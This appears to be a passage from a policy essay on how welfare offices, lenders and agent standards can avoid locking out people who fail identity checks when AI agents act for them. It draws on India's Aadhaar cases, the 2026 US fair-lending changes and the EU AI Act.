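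An agent's permission can last a year in the same way. Ruth would sign in once, with help if she needed it, and her agent could then read her record and submit her renewal without asking her for another code. A website can check the permission's signature without contacting anyone, but that check won't show whether Ruth has cancelled the permission. Long-lasting permissions therefore suit low-risk actions, and a change of bank account should always require a fresh approval.

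### Service first, review afterwards

Sometimes a service can help people first and settle their identity later. India's rules for its village nutrition and childcare centres have taken this approach, at least on paper. Staff were to help anyone without an Aadhaar card get one, and accept another document in the meantime so that they could still be served.

Accepting a request provisionally and confirming identity later suits renewals particularly well, because the money keeps going to an account the office already has on file. An impostor who renewed Ruth's housing benefit would gain nothing, since Ruth would receive it. The office could accept her agent's form on Friday, pay her for another 60 days and ask her to confirm her identity by any method in that time. The most it could lose is two months' benefit, if she has moved or died.

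For a change of bank account, the office can accept the request but delay its effect. It keeps paying the old account for two weeks and writes to the address on file, so the real claimant can object. A claimant whose old account has closed can't wait that long and should see a member of staff.

Paying first can also harm people, because if the office later decides that someone wasn't entitled, it may demand back money they have already spent on food. A fair version would recover overpayments only where the office can show dishonesty, and the office would have to count the rest as a cost of the policy. No trial appears to have compared paying first with checking first, so the case for paying first rests on reasoning about who could gain from the delay.

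### Gradual rollout

Andhra Pradesh began its smartcard project in 2006 and spent about four years solving problems in other districts before the trial started. Two years into the trial, it had converted half its payments, which was quick by international standards. The United States took more than 15 years to move all its Social Security payments to electronic transfer. Jharkhand put fingerprint machines in over 90% of its shops within six months.

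A slow rollout gives clerks time to correct records before a wrong one makes anyone miss a meal, but it also lets theft continue. In the eight Andhra districts, each year without the cards let thieves keep about $38.5 million in wages. Delay is therefore hard to defend in a scheme with heavy identity fraud, though not in one with very little.

An agency can run a new agent check silently on its website for three months, recording whom the check would have refused without refusing anyone. Staff can then contact those people, correct their phone numbers and registered names, and find out how many are impostors. The agency could switch the check on for one group at a time, starting with the group in which the fewest people would fail. Kotwal and Ramaswami had assumed that India would start with towns, where the signal was good and people were used to electronic payments.

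### Named helpers

A pension office could register helpers much as some states let a ration cardholder nominate a neighbour. Farah's father would name her once, on paper or at a counter, without using any software. Her agent would then be allowed only to renew his pension and read letters about it, and this permission would lapse after a year unless he confirmed it.

The risk is that a helper steals from or bullies the person being helped. Sending the father a letter whenever Farah's agent acts would expose some of this abuse, but not if she opens his post. An occasional visit or call to him alone is more reliable. The office should expect some people to help dozens of others, and should register, train and regularly audit them instead of blocking their phones as suspicious. Andhra Pradesh's rules for choosing its payment agents are a fair model, though the state found them difficult to satisfy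 everywhere. It looked for someone the village knew who had no family tie to village officials.

### Appeals to someone who can overrule

Many appeals fail because the person who hears them can't change anything. In India, a ration shop dealer can't correct an Aadhaar record, and the Aadhaar authority doesn't run the ration shops. India's electronics ministry says that complaints about failed checks are handled "in a time-bound manner in coordination with" the ministry in charge of each scheme. Claimants are better served by one official who can order the service to resume the same day and leave the offices to correct the record afterwards.

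Letting an official overrule the system weakens security, because it gives people a reason to bribe that official. The same random audits apply here. Appeals also need a deadline, and the benefit should continue until the official decides.

The agency can reduce appeals by making it harder to remove people. Muralidharan and colleagues argue that the government should bear the burden of proof for deleting a ration card, and should both visit the household and show at least 12 consecutive months without use. India's current six-month rule disables the card before anyone visits.

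When a website refuses an agent, its message should give the user a way to appeal. It could include a case number, the reason for the refusal, and a phone number for someone with the authority to reverse it. Ruth could then ring and quote the case number. If the refusal reaches only her agent, as an error code, she may never learn that there was anything to appeal.

### India's guarantee and what happened to it

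Indian law has required much of this for years, but it has not always prevented wrongful lockout. Under the Aadhaar Act, no eligible person may lose a benefit because she has no Aadhaar number or fails the check, and she must be offered another way to identify herself. The electronics ministry reminded parliament of these rules in March 2026. By then, Ganpat Shrimangale, who has no fingers to scan, had been without his pension for well over two years.

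When the Supreme Court upheld compulsory Aadhaar for welfare in 2018, the majority also relied on the government's guarantee that nobody would be refused. It treated studies of failed checks as "disputed questions of fact" and didn't examine them, according to The India Forum's *Rights in the Aadhaar Machine* (2025), an essay by the lawyer John Simte. Justice D.Y. Chandrachud, who dissented, thought the court should judge such a system by its actual effect on the most vulnerable.

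In April 2025 the court moved some way towards that view in Pragya Prasun v. Union of India. The petitioners included people with facial injuries or poor sight who couldn't pass video checks that told them to blink or line up their faces. The court held that the design of these checks was the barrier and that it breached the petitioners' constitutional rights. Its 20 directions require paper and offline options, acceptance of thumb impressions, and accessibility audits. They are aimed mainly at the regulators of banks, securities and telecoms, so a woman who fails a face check at a village food centre can rely on the court's reasoning more than on the directions themselves.

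On 14 October 2026 the social justice ministry issued new rules for people who have no Aadhaar number or whose biometrics fail, according to the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala. The Indian Awaaz's *Govt makes Aadhaar mandatory for Children Scheme of PM CARES* (2026) sets out the terms for one scholarship scheme for schoolchildren, under which no child is to lose the money because of a problem with Aadhaar. An adult without an Aadhaar number can show a voter card, driving licence, passport or ration card, among other documents. A child without a number can show proof of age and the receipt for an Aadhaar application.

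The list is useful because a clerk can check a document against it without using his judgement. But to have the child's receipt, a family must already have applied for the number it lacks. If the check fails, the ministry offers other biometrics or a one-time code "wherever feasible", which leaves the clerk to decide what is feasible.

The guarantee fails at the counter because sending someone home is easier for a dealer than using the exception, and usually leaves no record. The state could build the exception into the machine, so that after a third failed scan the screen opens the manual option and asks for a document. The dealer couldn't close the sale without recording what the customer received, and the state would replace that grain like any other. A dealer could still enter a false record, but an auditor could call the listed customers to check.

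### What the law requires

Legal duties to people who fail a check depend heavily on what they were trying to get. The US Supreme Court's 1970 decision in Goldberg v. Kelly requires a state to offer a hearing before it stops someone's welfare payments. This rule protects people who already receive a benefit much better than people applying for one.

Lenders must give rejected applicants a notice that states the specific principal reasons and accurately describes the factors considered. In 2023 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) warned lenders that use AI not to tick a reason on a standard form unless it was the true one. It withdrew the warning in May 2025, but the duty is in the credit regulation and the 2026 changes did not alter it, as Guda and colleagues note. It is less clear what the lender had to tell the one person in nine who couldn't start its application because they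 had no second contact channel, since someone stopped at the first screen may not count as having applied.

The 2026 amendments to Regulation B were published on 22 April and took effect on 21 July. CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, the agency's page on the regulation, lists three changes. The agency removed the "effects test" and declared that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't recognise disparate-impact liability, which NCLC, the National Consumer Law Center, explains as liability for a practice that looks neutral but works against a protected group. The agency also narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants to focus on statements showing an intent to discriminate, and restricted credit programmes for disadvantaged groups.

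The Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims in August (Berry, 2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*). An applicant refused for lack of an email account has probably lost less protection than the headlines suggest, because even the old test applied only where the lender had no legitimate business reason for its rule, and stopping fraud is a legitimate reason. But the risk of such a claim gave lenders some reason to look for a less restrictive rule that worked as well, and that reason is now weaker.

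It is unclear whether the courts will accept the new reading of the Act, according to *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, a guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig. On 29 October the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued to block the changes, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from NCLC, which is representing the plaintiffs.

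European law comes closer to requiring someone who can overrule the system. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that uses AI to judge creditworthiness must assign oversight to people who have the competence, training and authority for it and who can halt the system. The EU has postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. But the Act's list of high-risk systems leaves out biometric tools that only confirm a person's claimed identity, so these duties may not cover a face check at the front of a website. European data-protection law also lets people ask for human review of some automated decisions with serious effects, which could plausibly include being locked out of a benefit.

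No published agent standard appears to require a fallback. For example, a server that accepts only a face scan can comply with the Model Context Protocol. American bank regulators revised their main guidance on models in April 2026 and explicitly left out AI agents.

A short clause in a standard could require any service that refuses an agent to name another route the person can use without the missing credential, and to extend any deadline until the person has had time to use that route. NIST's cybersecurity centre was still taking comments on its agent-identity project in November, so there is time to propose such a clause.
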